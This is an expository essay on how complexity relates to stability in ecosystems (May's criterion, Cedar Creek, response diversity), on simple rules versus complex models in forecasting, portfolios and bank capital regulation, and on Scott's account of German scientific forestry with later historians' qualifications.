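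The community is therefore stable only if *d* > σ√(*nC*). The fourth step is informal, but May reached the same condition through random matrix theory, which describes how large tables of random numbers behave.

For example, let *d* = 1, σ = 0.25 and *C* = 0.2. With 50 species, σ√(*nC*) is 0.25 × √10 = 0.79, so the community is stable. With 100 species it is 0.25 × √20 = 1.12, so the community is unstable. The limit is 80 species.

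Stronger interactions can also push a community past the limit, and doubling their strength has the same effect as quadrupling the number of species. A community of 200 species with the same σ would be stable if each species affected fewer than 8% of the others. The criterion therefore limits a combination of size, connections and interaction strength, and a large community can stay within it by having few or weak links.

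The limit is sharp only for large communities. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) simulated a million random communities of each size, with *d* = 1, σ = 0.4 and every species linked to every other. May's formula puts the limit for these communities at about six species. Nearly all the communities with two species were stable, as were 87% of those with seven, but none of those with 40 were.

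### Structure instead of size

Real species do not affect one another at random. When two species compete, a rise in one reduces the other, which lets the first rise further, so the disturbance grows. Predation instead dampens disturbances, because extra prey feed more predators, which eat the extra prey.

*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) adds this difference to May's formula as ρ, the correlation between one species' effect on another and the effect in return. ρ is negative for predators and prey because one gains where the other loses. The condition becomes *d* > σ√(*nC*)(1 + ρ). If ρ is −0.5, the right-hand side for the 100 species in the example falls from 1.12 to 0.56, so the community is stable, and the limit rises from 80 species to 320. Competition and mutual help make ρ positive, which lowers the limit.

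Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, replaced the random numbers with a method that engineers use to prove that a machine will settle down. The method needs a measure of the total disturbance that always shrinks. The simplest is the sum of squares, *V* = *y*₁² + *y*₂² + …, where each *y* is how far one species is from its usual level. If each extra unit of prey speeds up the predator's growth by *b*, and each extra unit of predator slows the prey's growth by *c*, the pair adds 2(*b* − *c*)*y*₁*y*₂ to the rate at which *V* changes.

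If *b* equals *c*, the pair adds nothing, however strong the link is. A community made up entirely of such pairs is stable with any number of species, as long as each species limits its own growth. More generally, a community is stable if the combined imbalances between its species are too weak to overcome the weakest self-regulation among them. Real pairs are seldom balanced in this way, because predators turn only part of their food into growth. Thorne therefore also gives each species its own weight in the sum, so that unequal effects can cancel. A community that fails one of these tests may still pass another. Thorne did not apply the tests to data from any real ecosystem.

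Links that change over time can also help stability. *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* (Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues, 2026) lets the strengths of the links in May's model vary at random instead of staying fixed. A disturbance can grow only while the links that reinforce it last, so it never becomes large if the links change quickly enough. The limit on complexity was always higher than May's and rose as the links changed faster. The result is exact for the paper's linear model, and simulations of a more realistic ecological model behaved similarly.

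All this theory implies that the number of species alone is a poor guide to stability. *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (2015) reached the same conclusion from a wider range of models, some of which were most stable only with many strong links.

### Tests on real ecosystems

To test May's criterion, ecologists need to know how strongly species affect one another, which is hard to measure. In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) estimated these effects for 116 food webs from seas, lakes and land, using published models of who eats whom and how much. They then calculated how much self-regulation each web would need to be stable. Neither the number of species nor the share of species pairs that interact made any difference. May's combined measure, σ√(*nC*), explained only about 4% of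 the variation in stability.

They next altered the food webs to find out why. When they replaced the estimated interaction strengths with draws from a bell curve, complexity explained about 65% of the variation in stability, and more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted. When they removed the correlation between predators' effects on prey and prey's effects on predators, complexity explained 20%. The real webs had many weak links and a few strong ones, and this pattern contributed most to their stability.

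The finding about weak links conflicts with Allesina and Tang, who concluded that a large share of weak links can make a predator-prey network less stable. Jacquet and colleagues point out that the theory describes very large networks, whereas their webs had 6 to 54 species or groups of species. In webs this small, a cluster of two to five species often determined whether the whole web was stable.

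These results are calculated from models and cover only small disturbances. Nobody observed the 116 ecosystems recovering from a disturbance. The researchers also left out self-regulation because they had no data on it. If self-regulation is stronger in more complex webs, it could also keep those webs stable.

In *Complexity–stability trade-off in empirical microbial ecosystems*, Yonatan, Amit and colleagues (2022) looked for the limit in microbial communities from different sites on the human body and from sponges in different parts of the sea. Such communities can contain thousands of kinds of microbe, too many to measure every interaction, so the researchers estimated the overall level of interaction indirectly. Amit explains the idea in *Human and sponge microbial communities exhibit a stability-complexity tradeoff*. If microbes hardly affect one another, the kinds that two people share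 should be about equally common in both, whatever other microbes each person has. If they affect one another strongly, a small difference in which species are present can change how common the shared ones are.

Communities with many species had weak interactions by this measure, while those with few species had strong or weak ones. May's criterion implies this pattern, because a community with many species and strong interactions would not last. Interaction strength was estimated indirectly, so this is weaker evidence than direct measurements would be.

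The two studies seem to disagree because they tested different things. Yonatan and colleagues asked whether high diversity and strong interactions occur together, while Jacquet and colleagues asked whether more complex webs are less stable. Jacquet and colleagues also found that interaction strengths varied less in webs with more species and links. This is a similar trade-off, although it did not fully explain their main result. May's limit can therefore be real even if larger ecosystems are no less stable than smaller ones.

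### The Cedar Creek experiment

A community that returns to its usual level after a small disturbance may still vary from year to year. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) describes an experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota that tested whether diversity reduces this variation. Researchers sowed 168 plots, each nine metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species chosen at random from 18 prairie perennials. They weeded out any other species three or four times a year. Every August from 1996 to 2005, they cut, dried and weighed strips of vegetation. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade.

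A plot's stability was its average yield divided by the standard deviation of that yield from year to year, after removing any long-term trend. A plot that averages 100 grams with a standard deviation of 25 grams scores 4. Plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one, but individual species became less stable as the number of species in the plot rose.

Averaging explains how both can happen. Suppose a plot has *n* species, each with an average yield of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and the yields of any two species have a correlation of *r*. The average total is *nm*. The variance of the total is *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*², where the second term reflects the species' tendency to have good and bad years together. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives

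(*s*/*m*) × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*).

The first factor is the relative variability of a single species, and the square root determines how much of it remains in the total. Ecologists call this reduction the portfolio effect, because investors reduce risk the same way, by holding many different shares.

| Number of species | Share of variability left if *r* = 0 | Share left if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
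| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

When species' yields vary independently, 16 species together have 25% of the variability of a single species. When the yields have a correlation of 0.5, the first few species provide most of the benefit, and adding more can never reduce variability below 71% of that of a single species. Shared causes of failure limit the value of duplicate machine parts in much the same way.

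The formula assumes that a species varies as much in a mixture as it does alone, but smaller populations tend to vary more relative to their size. At Cedar Creek, a species' variance rose with about the 1.6th power of its biomass, so a species with one-sixteenth of the biomass has about 1.74 times the relative variability. If sixteen such species varied independently, their total would have 0.25 × 1.74, or about 0.44, of the relative variability of a single-species plot. The actual figure was about 0.59, since 70% more stability means dividing the relative variability by 1.7. Some of the gap is probably due to weather, which affects every species in a plot at once.

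Diversity also raised the average yield. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species produced 2.8 times as much as plots with one, so a swing of a given size was smaller relative to the total. Tilman and colleagues found no sign that species in richer plots did more to make up for one another's losses by growing in years when others shrank. Averaging and higher yields were enough to account for the result.

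Results from other grasslands are similar for whole communities but less clear for single species. *Diversity Promotes Temporal Stability across Levels of Ecosystem Organization in Experimental Grasslands* (Proulx, Wirth and colleagues, 2010) used seven years of data from 82 plots in Jena, Germany, with up to 60 plant species each. Plant growth and insect numbers above ground were steadier in plots with more plant species, but earthworms, soil nutrients and soil moisture showed no clear effect. Common groups of parasitic wasps were also steadier in these plots, unlike the single species at Cedar Creek.

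Whether single species have steadier populations in more diverse plots depends partly on how researchers count species and how much weight they give each one. Pan, Hautier and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities*, analysed 8,243 plots of natural vegetation on five continents. When they counted the species present in a typical year and gave every species equal weight, richer plots had slightly steadier populations, with an average correlation of 0.09. When they gave common species more weight, the correlation was −0.08. When they counted every species seen over the whole period, it was −0.18 with equal weights and −0.21 with more weight on common species. All four correlations are weak. In richer plots, rare species tended to be steadier, while the most common ones were no steadier or were less steady.

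### Resistance, recovery and variability

An ecosystem's variability over the years does not show how it will respond to a particular shock. Ecologists therefore also measure resistance, which is how little the system changes during a shock, and recovery, which is how fully or quickly it returns afterwards. If a drought cuts one meadow's growth by half for a year and another's by a fifth for ten years, the first has less resistance but recovers faster.

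Diversity can improve one kind of stability without improving another. Tilman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which other researchers imposed an eight-week drought on grassland plots. The more diverse plots had been steadier over the previous four years, but they lost the same proportion of their growth as the less diverse ones. They lost more in absolute terms because they had more growth to begin with. Suppose a diverse plot has 280 grams of vegetation, a less diverse one has 100, and each loses 30%. The first loses 84 grams and the second loses 30, but the first still has almost three times as much left. Whether the diverse plot did worse depends on whether its owner cares about how much was lost or how much remains.

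In other experiments, diversity has lowered resistance even in proportional terms. Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, cite a study of microbes in which communities with more species varied less over time but resisted warming less well. In their own experiment, they grew five species of diatom (single-celled algae) from the North Sea, alone and in mixtures of two, four and five. They exposed these cultures to gradual warming, daily temperature swings, or both. They used the results for each species alone to calculate how stable each mixture would be if the species did not affect one another's responses.

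On average, the mixtures were more stable than this calculation predicted. But the advantage was largest for pairs and smaller for mixtures of four or five species, and under gradual warming it became a disadvantage in the richer mixtures. Those mixtures also had less resistance than expected. Kunze and colleagues suggest that a richer mixture is more likely to include a species that grows very fast in good conditions but copes badly with stress, so the mixture loses its best producer when stress comes. Five species allow only five mixtures of four and one of all five, so the decline may be due as much to which species were present as to how many there were.

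An ecosystem can also keep working while it loses species. In *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) cut squares of turf from 39 German grasslands, divided each into four, and moved all 156 pieces to a garden in Marburg. They then mowed each piece once or twice a year, with or without fertiliser. They already knew from 15 years of field records how 96 plant species respond to more intensive farming. Forty-seven became more common, 39 became less common, and ten did neither consistently. A piece with a mixture of these types had high response diversity, meaning that its species react differently to the same change.

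Two years later, pieces with high response diversity had changed less in greenness, a sign of plant growth that the researchers measured with a scanner. But they had also lost more species without gaining new ones. Species that did well under the new treatment apparently compensated for those that disappeared. In pieces with low response diversity, new species were more likely to replace the lost ones.

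### Graceful failure and survivorship

The mixed turf failed gracefully when judged by greenness, losing parts gradually while continuing to grow. This depended on species that do the same work but respond differently to the same change. More plants of the same species would not have helped, just as running more copies of a faulty program does not help.

Growth can also stay steady while an ecosystem becomes less able to cope with change. When Pitzer and colleagues made the treatment more intensive than in the original field, response diversity fell, because the species that remained were mostly those that benefit from intensive use. If conditions changed again and harmed these species, fewer others would be left to take over. Someone who monitored only greenness would miss this decline. To notice it in time, they would also have to count the species and know how each responds.

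Long records of species abundance may provide another warning of instability. Megías, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent determination of stability regimes in natural ecological communities*, developed a way to use such records to estimate whether a community is stable, without measuring each interaction between species. In their model, the boundary of stability lies where the standard deviation of a typical species' abundance equals its average. A species that averages 100 individuals is on the stable side if its standard deviation is 50, but at 150 it would spend much of its time close to extinction. They applied the method to communities that included tropical forests and plankton, and found some on each side of the boundary. The method still relies on a simplified model in which species interact at random.

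The ecosystems that exist today are also a selected sample. In the simulations from 2018, about 13% of random communities with seven species were unstable, and almost none of those with two species were. Suppose 1,000 of each formed, and an ecologist arrived after the unstable ones had collapsed. The ecologist would find about 1,000 small communities and 866 larger ones, all stable, and might conclude that size has no effect on stability. The 116 food webs that Jacquet and colleagues studied had likewise all survived long enough for someone to model them.

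Selection can also work within a community. The unstable community of 100 species in the earlier example could lose species until the rest can live together. An ecologist who arrived later would see the stable community but miss the extinctions that helped produce it. Those extinctions might have harmed people who depended on the lost species.

Survivorship may only partly explain why food webs are stable. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that species that join a food web later tend to have broader diets. Each then depends only a little on any one prey, so weak links accumulate as the web grows. If so, the structure that protects large food webs comes partly from how they form, and fewer webs have to collapse before stable ones remain. Neither explanation covers disturbances new to the ecosystem, such as a disease from another continent.

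The Cedar Creek experiment is better evidence that diversity itself helps than the age of any forest is, because the researchers chose the mixtures at random and counted the unsteady plots along with the steady ones. The individual species had long survived on the prairie, but not in those particular combinations. A new system whose parts have never worked together has not been through a filter like the one that shaped old ecosystems, so the survival of those ecosystems gives little reason to expect the new system to be stable. It could still benefit from averaging if its parts don't all respond to a shock in the same way.

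## Simple rules and complex models under uncertainty

A sample of data contains accidents as well as lasting patterns. A statistical model with many adjustable parameters can fit both, which can make its predictions worse because the accidents will not recur. This is a reason to prefer simple models, meaning those with few parameters, even when a complicated model fits past data better.

### Bias and variance

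Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is variation that no model could predict.

Suppose the true average of some quantity is 12, and single measurements vary around it with a variance of 36. A forecaster who ignores the data and always predicts 10 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so the expected squared error, apart from noise, is 4. A forecaster who averages *n* measurements has no bias and a variance of 36/*n*. With four measurements the variance is 9, so ignoring the data works better. With nine measurements the two forecasters tie, and with 36 the average has an error of 1.

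In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They treat a cubic curve (a polynomial of degree 3) as the true pattern for the year, draw 30 noisy readings, fit curves of different degrees to them, and measure how well each curve predicts the whole year. Over many such samples, curves of degree 1 and 2 were too simple to follow the seasons. Degree 3 predicted best, and from degree 4 upwards the error grew because the curves fitted the noise. Degree 2 had a lower error on average than degree 10, even though only a degree 10 curve can reproduce the true pattern exactly.

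When data are limited, a model with the correct formula can forecast less accurately than a simpler one. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) generated artificial share prices from a known formula, then forecast their volatility with models of varying complexity. The model with the correct formula did not outperform a much simpler one until it had more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years.

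### Equal shares and optimized portfolios

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares about the average and the variance of returns should divide money among assets. His method requires an average return and a variance for each asset and a covariance for every pair. For 25 assets, that means estimating 350 numbers (25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances). Putting an equal share into each asset requires no estimates, and Markowitz did this with his own retirement savings.

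DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the models was consistently better. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal shares with 25 assets. With 50 assets it would need more than 6,000 months, while investors usually have five or ten years of data.

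The method needs so much data because it turns small errors in the estimates into large errors in the portfolio. Suppose two shares both return 8% a year on average, are equally volatile, and nearly always move together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best choice is to hold equal amounts. But if an investor estimates one share's return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the money into that share, raising the extra 535% by selling borrowed shares of the other.

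DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares as a benchmark and did not recommend them. They found that optimizing should do better when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best possible portfolio is much better than the equal one. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal shares on every set of assets, but more strategies beat them on some sets than in the earlier study. The basic method earned more than twice as much return per unit of risk as equal shares on one set of 24 American stock portfolios, but less than a third as much as equal shares on a set of industries. An investor would have had to know beforehand which case to expect.

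### Leverage and risk-weighted capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets at less than their full value. Under the first international agreement from the Basel Committee, which coordinates bank rules across countries, mortgages counted at half their value and company loans in full. A bank with £80 billion of mortgages, £20 billion of company loans and £4.8 billion of capital had a leverage ratio of 4.8%. Its risk-weighted assets were £60 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio was 8%, the minimum the agreement allowed.

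That 1988 agreement, Basel I, was 30 pages long. Its 2004 successor, Basel II, was 347 pages long and encouraged banks to estimate risks with their own models. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations at a large bank rose from fewer than ten to several million within a generation. A typical model of loan losses was based on 20 to 30 years of data, which might include one crisis.

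They tested both ratios on about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis, 37 of these banks failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a highly significant difference. In a regression with both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

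Among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the ranking reversed. The risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of the 442 failures, but the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets, a shift that a risk-weighted ratio would show better. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks because their assets are easier to assess.

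To see which explanation was more likely, they predicted failures among these banks from five standard indicators together and from each indicator alone. With data on 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than any single indicator, and worse than a constant prediction that ignored differences between banks. With 1,000 banks, it did better than the constant but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. So a five-indicator model can predict poorly from a small sample even when the banks are simple. But this test didn't compare leverage with risk weights, so it does little to show which explanation is more likely.

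Later studies give some support to each. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) examined 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better in North America, where regulators already limited leverage, and the leverage ratio predicted it better elsewhere. Since all the banks were large, the simplicity of small banks cannot explain this reversal, though other regional differences might. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 among American banks, all of which had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. For the largest tenth of banks, the leverage ratio was the better predictor, and the risk-weighted ratio added nothing significant to it. For smaller banks, both ratios mattered. Here bank size seems to explain the difference, although the two ratios' overall accuracy was close even for large banks.

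Earlier American studies that Yang reviews also conflict. One covered bank failures from 1989 to 1993 and found that the two ratios predicted failure equally well up to two years ahead, but that the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. Another covered 1992 to 2012 and found the leverage ratio slightly better. The strong result for the leverage ratio therefore applies to very large banks in one crisis, mostly in countries that had not regulated it.

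### A decision tree for bank failure

Aikman and colleagues expanded the comparison of large banks to 116 banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed between 2007 and 2009. For each of 11 indicators, they chose the threshold that best separated the banks that failed from those that survived. The leverage ratio was below 4.15% at 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap for the risk-weighted ratio was 22 points. Among measures of funding, the simple ratio of loans to deposits had a gap of 34 points, while a more elaborate ratio that weights each asset and source of funding by its stability had a gap of 14.

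This is not independent confirmation, because Haldane and Madouros had presented early results from the same project. The researchers also had to judge which banks had failed, since governments rescued many that would otherwise have defaulted.

A decision tree can combine several indicators without estimating a weight for each. Emergency doctors have used one for chest pain that starts with the ST segment of the ECG. The tree for banks asks up to four questions:

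1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, the bank gets a red flag.
2. Is the bank's stock market value less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, it gets a red flag.
3. Has it borrowed less than about $177 billion from financial institutions and markets? If so, it gets a green flag.
4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, it gets a green flag, and otherwise a red one.

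The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so it gets a red flag at the first question. Its other figures looked healthy, and a regression might have let them offset its low capital. UBS later needed a government rescue. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions and gets a green flag at the fourth, but it failed because it held large amounts of risky mortgages, which none of the questions covers.

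Over the whole sample, the tree flagged 82% of the failures and 50% of the survivors. The leverage ratio alone did slightly better if missing a failure is as bad as a false alarm, but the tree did better if missing a failure is much worse.

Aikman and colleagues compared trees with logistic regression, which estimates a weight for every indicator. They fitted both to a random 70% of the banks, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this 1,000 times. With four indicators, regression did better than trees that an algorithm had built, but it did not beat the tree above, which the researchers had arranged by economic reasoning. With three indicators, the algorithm's trees tended to do better than regression. Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate, which favours the tree if a supervisor has to explain a red flag to a bank's managers.

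### Capital rules in a simulation

Deciding how much capital banks need is a different task from predicting which ones will fail. To compare rules for setting capital, Aikman and colleagues simulated a typical large British bank's loans to companies. They cut the credit-rating agency Moody's records of bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 into overlapping ten-year blocks, then joined blocks at random into 100 histories of 100,000 years each. They applied three rules to these histories. Basel I's rule required capital equal to 8% of every company loan. Basel II's standard rule set a fixed percentage for each credit rating. The model-based rule estimated the probability of default from the previous five years and aimed for enough capital to cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

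| Loans | Model-based rule | Flat 8% | Fixed by credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rated B (risky) | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Rated CCC to C (riskiest) | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |

The table gives the share of years in which losses exceeded capital. For the whole portfolio, the model-based rule failed at ten times its target rate of 0.1%. After a few calm years, the last wave of defaults dropped out of the rule's five-year window, so the rule required little capital just before the next wave. It also required only two-thirds as much capital on average as the simpler rules, which makes the comparison unfair. But the fixed rule still did better when the researchers scaled down its percentages to require the same average capital.

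The model-based rule did much better on the riskiest loans. These loans default often, so even five years of data are informative, and a flat 8% capital requirement is far too low. But the model-based rule required two to three times as much capital as the other rules.

Lengthening the window to about 20 years brought the model-based rule close to its target. Adding a floor that kept the estimated probability of default from falling below half its long-run average also worked. With the floor, losses never exceeded capital for loans rated AA to B, and the rule generally needed less capital than the fixed percentages. For the riskiest loans, the floor cut the number of failures by about a third. It probably helps because it uses information from the long record that the five-year window leaves out.

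The simulation assumes that banks do not change their behaviour in response to the rule. It also does not vindicate Basel I, which required too little capital overall before the crisis.

### Gaming and requisite variety

Banks respond to rules. The leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank at the limit can raise its expected return by replacing bonds with loans. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

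In *The leverage ratio*, Smith describes a test of this objection on more than 650 European Union banks from 2005 to 2014. After the Basel Committee proposed a leverage requirement, banks below the 3% threshold did take more risk. Their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets rose by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than at other banks. Each such point raised a bank's odds of distress by 1% to 3.5%, while each extra point on the leverage ratio cut them by 40% to 50%. Using the highest estimates for both the added risk and its effect, the odds of distress rise by about 9%, which an extra quarter of a point on the leverage ratio would more than offset. Smith works at the Bank of England, which has an interest in defending its own leverage rule, but the estimated benefit of extra capital is much larger than the harm from added risk.

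Complex rules also encourage gaming. Yang cites evidence that banks reported their assets as less risky after they began to use their own models, and that the effect was strongest at banks with little capital. Aikman and colleagues argue that supervisors can spot gaming more easily when the rule is simple. They are probably right about the leverage ratio, since a supervisor can check a single division more easily than a few million estimates.

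A more general objection is that a single ratio cannot control something as varied as a bank. It rests on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby stated in the 1950s. In the law's simplest case, a regulator faces *d* possible disturbances and has *r* possible responses, and no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible results below *d*/*r*. With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four results remain possible, and holding the result constant would take 12 responses.

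Ashby's law applies only partly to capital, because capital absorbs a loss of a given size whether it came from mortgages, fraud or a war, so one response covers many disturbances. Ashby recognised such cases and gave the example of a tortoise's shell, which protects against many kinds of blow. His law is also about the number of responses, not the number of parameters, so a risk model with a million parameters may add little variety, since it mostly adjusts the size of one response, the amount of capital.

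But capital does little for a bank whose lenders all want their money back at once, so regulators need a separate rule for funding. The evidence from Buckmann and colleagues fits this. For identifying up to about 80% of the failures among their 76 banks, the leverage ratio alone did as well as a combination of leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding. Above 80%, the combination, which is still much simpler than a bank's internal models, raised fewer false alarms and allowed each rule to be looser. To identify 85% of failures, the leverage threshold would have to be 5% on its own but only 4.15% in the combination.

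### Models with more parameters than data

Many large neural networks predict well despite having far more parameters than training examples, although the temperature example suggests they should predict badly. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as in the temperature example. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every observation exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

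A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has *n* observations and *p* inputs, which are independent, normally distributed and on the same scale. If *p* is less than *n* − 1, the variance of an ordinary least-squares prediction is *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) times the noise. If *p* is greater than *n* + 1, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Choosing the set with the smallest sum of squares gives a variance of *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) times the noise. For 30 observations:

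| Inputs | Variance, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 28 |
| 32 | 30 |
| 60 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.1 |

With about 30 inputs, hardly any sets of coefficients fit the data, and the model needs extreme ones to match the noise. With 300, it can spread the noise over many small coefficients. This reduces variance but can increase bias, because small coefficients also understate real effects. A very large model predicts well only if its training method favours solutions that resemble the truth. Neural networks often seem to meet this condition, though researchers still debate why.

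Counting parameters is therefore an unreliable test for overfitting. The case for simple bank rules still holds, because double descent describes error on new data from the same source as the training data. A larger model would not have helped a bank whose five-year data window contained no crisis.

### When each kind of rule wins

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A complex model should perform better under conditions close to risk, when there are many relevant examples and the future resembles them. Hospitals record huge numbers of ECGs, and heart rhythms do not change in response to how they are read, so it is unsurprising that a neural network outperformed the ST-segment rule. A simple rule should perform better when the important events are rare, there is little past data or conditions change,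 as with failures of very large banks. It can still do much worse if it leaves out something important, as the flat 8% did for the riskiest loans. Where people will try to game the rule and failures are very harmful, a complex model with a simple floor, or a few different simple rules, should be safer than any single measure.

Bank regulation now largely follows this last pattern. The Basel framework requires capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets and, separately, a leverage ratio of at least 3%, which also counts off-balance-sheet commitments. It also limits how much a bank can benefit from using internal models, because its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. If that figure is £100 billion and the bank's models give £50 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. Regulators still have to decide how strict each measure should be. Haldane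 and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed leverage ratios above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

The UK set its minimum leverage ratio for large banks at 3.25% in 2017 and left deposits at the central bank out of the calculation. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has since proposed changes to its leverage rules, and HM Treasury welcomed the proposals in *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026). The committee is keeping its separate benchmark of 13% for major banks' risk-weighted capital, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). One drawback of a leverage ratio is that it discourages banks from dealing in safe government bonds. But Alexander reports in *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* (2026) that an industry panel thought the market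 for British government bonds would need help beyond changes to the leverage ratio.

American banks must meet a leverage ratio of 4%, and the largest must also meet one that includes off-balance-sheet commitments. Since 2010 the law has required banks that use their own models to hold at least as much capital as they would under the standard rules. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize new risk-weighted rules in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Small banks can skip the risk-weighted calculation if they meet a leverage ratio well above 4%. Haldane and Madouros found risk weights more informative for small banks, but the higher ratio leaves more room for error.

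The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests, which use complex models to estimate what large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will now average the results over two years and invite comments on its models and scenarios every year. If the errors in the two years are independent, averaging halves their variance, but a bank's capital requirement will respond more slowly when its condition changes. Opening the models to comment lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also helps banks find assets whose risks the models underestimate.

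## What is lost when a system is rebuilt to be legible

A stress test can make a bank more legible without changing what the bank does. A regulator could also make banks legible by permitting only a few standard kinds of loan, but some customers would then lose loans they relied on. AI researchers can likewise study a neural network after training it, or train it from the start with very few connections, which usually makes it less capable. If an inspector misreads a system, it still works as before and someone can look again, but rebuilding it to be legible may remove parts that were useful in ways nobody had recorded.

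### Scott's account of German forestry

James Scott illustrated this danger in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the history of forestry in Prussia and Saxony. In the late eighteenth century, officials there feared a wood shortage and wanted to know how much their forests could yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann surveyed a sample plot by having assistants walk through it side by side, marking every tree with a nail in one of five colours according to its size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over gave the count. Mathematicians then calculated how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters used the resulting tables to estimate the yield of whole forests.

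After describing the forest in tables, the foresters rebuilt it to match those tables. They cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce was the favourite because it was hardy and grew fast. Workers with little training could look after such a forest, and a forester could predict the harvest from his office.

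The first crop took about 80 years to mature and grew very well. The tables covered only timber, so they left out the grazing, food and medicines that peasants lost with the old forest. The second crop often grew less well. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. He argues that the first crop had lived off nutrients built up by the old forest, and that clearing the forest floor had removed much of the life that renewed the soil. Trees of one age and species were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later put up nest boxes for the missing birds and brought in ant colonies.

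The delay makes this story worrying for safety. For decades, a forester who measured only timber would have concluded that the new forest was better in every way.

### Historians and harvest records

Scott called the story a parable, and parts of it are oversimplified. The plantations often replaced degraded woodland rather than healthy old forest. Küster (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, explains that people had been degrading these woodlands since Roman times, and that foresters planted conifers because they grow even on poor, over-exploited soil. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, write that Germany's forests had no central administration except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany, and that forest cover in Europe shrank for centuries, then recovered after modern forestry arrived.

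Foresters also disagreed among themselves about single-species plantations, and some were warning of disease and exhausted soil by the 1880s, according to *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures* (Jönsson, 2024). Henrik Hesselman, who directed Sweden's forestry research institute, wanted the largest sustainable harvests and supported clearcutting in the north. Yet he called pure fir plantations on old beech land "abominations", because his soil research had convinced him that leaves from broadleaved trees kept conifer forests fertile. He reached this criticism by measuring more of the forest, so measurement itself was not the problem.

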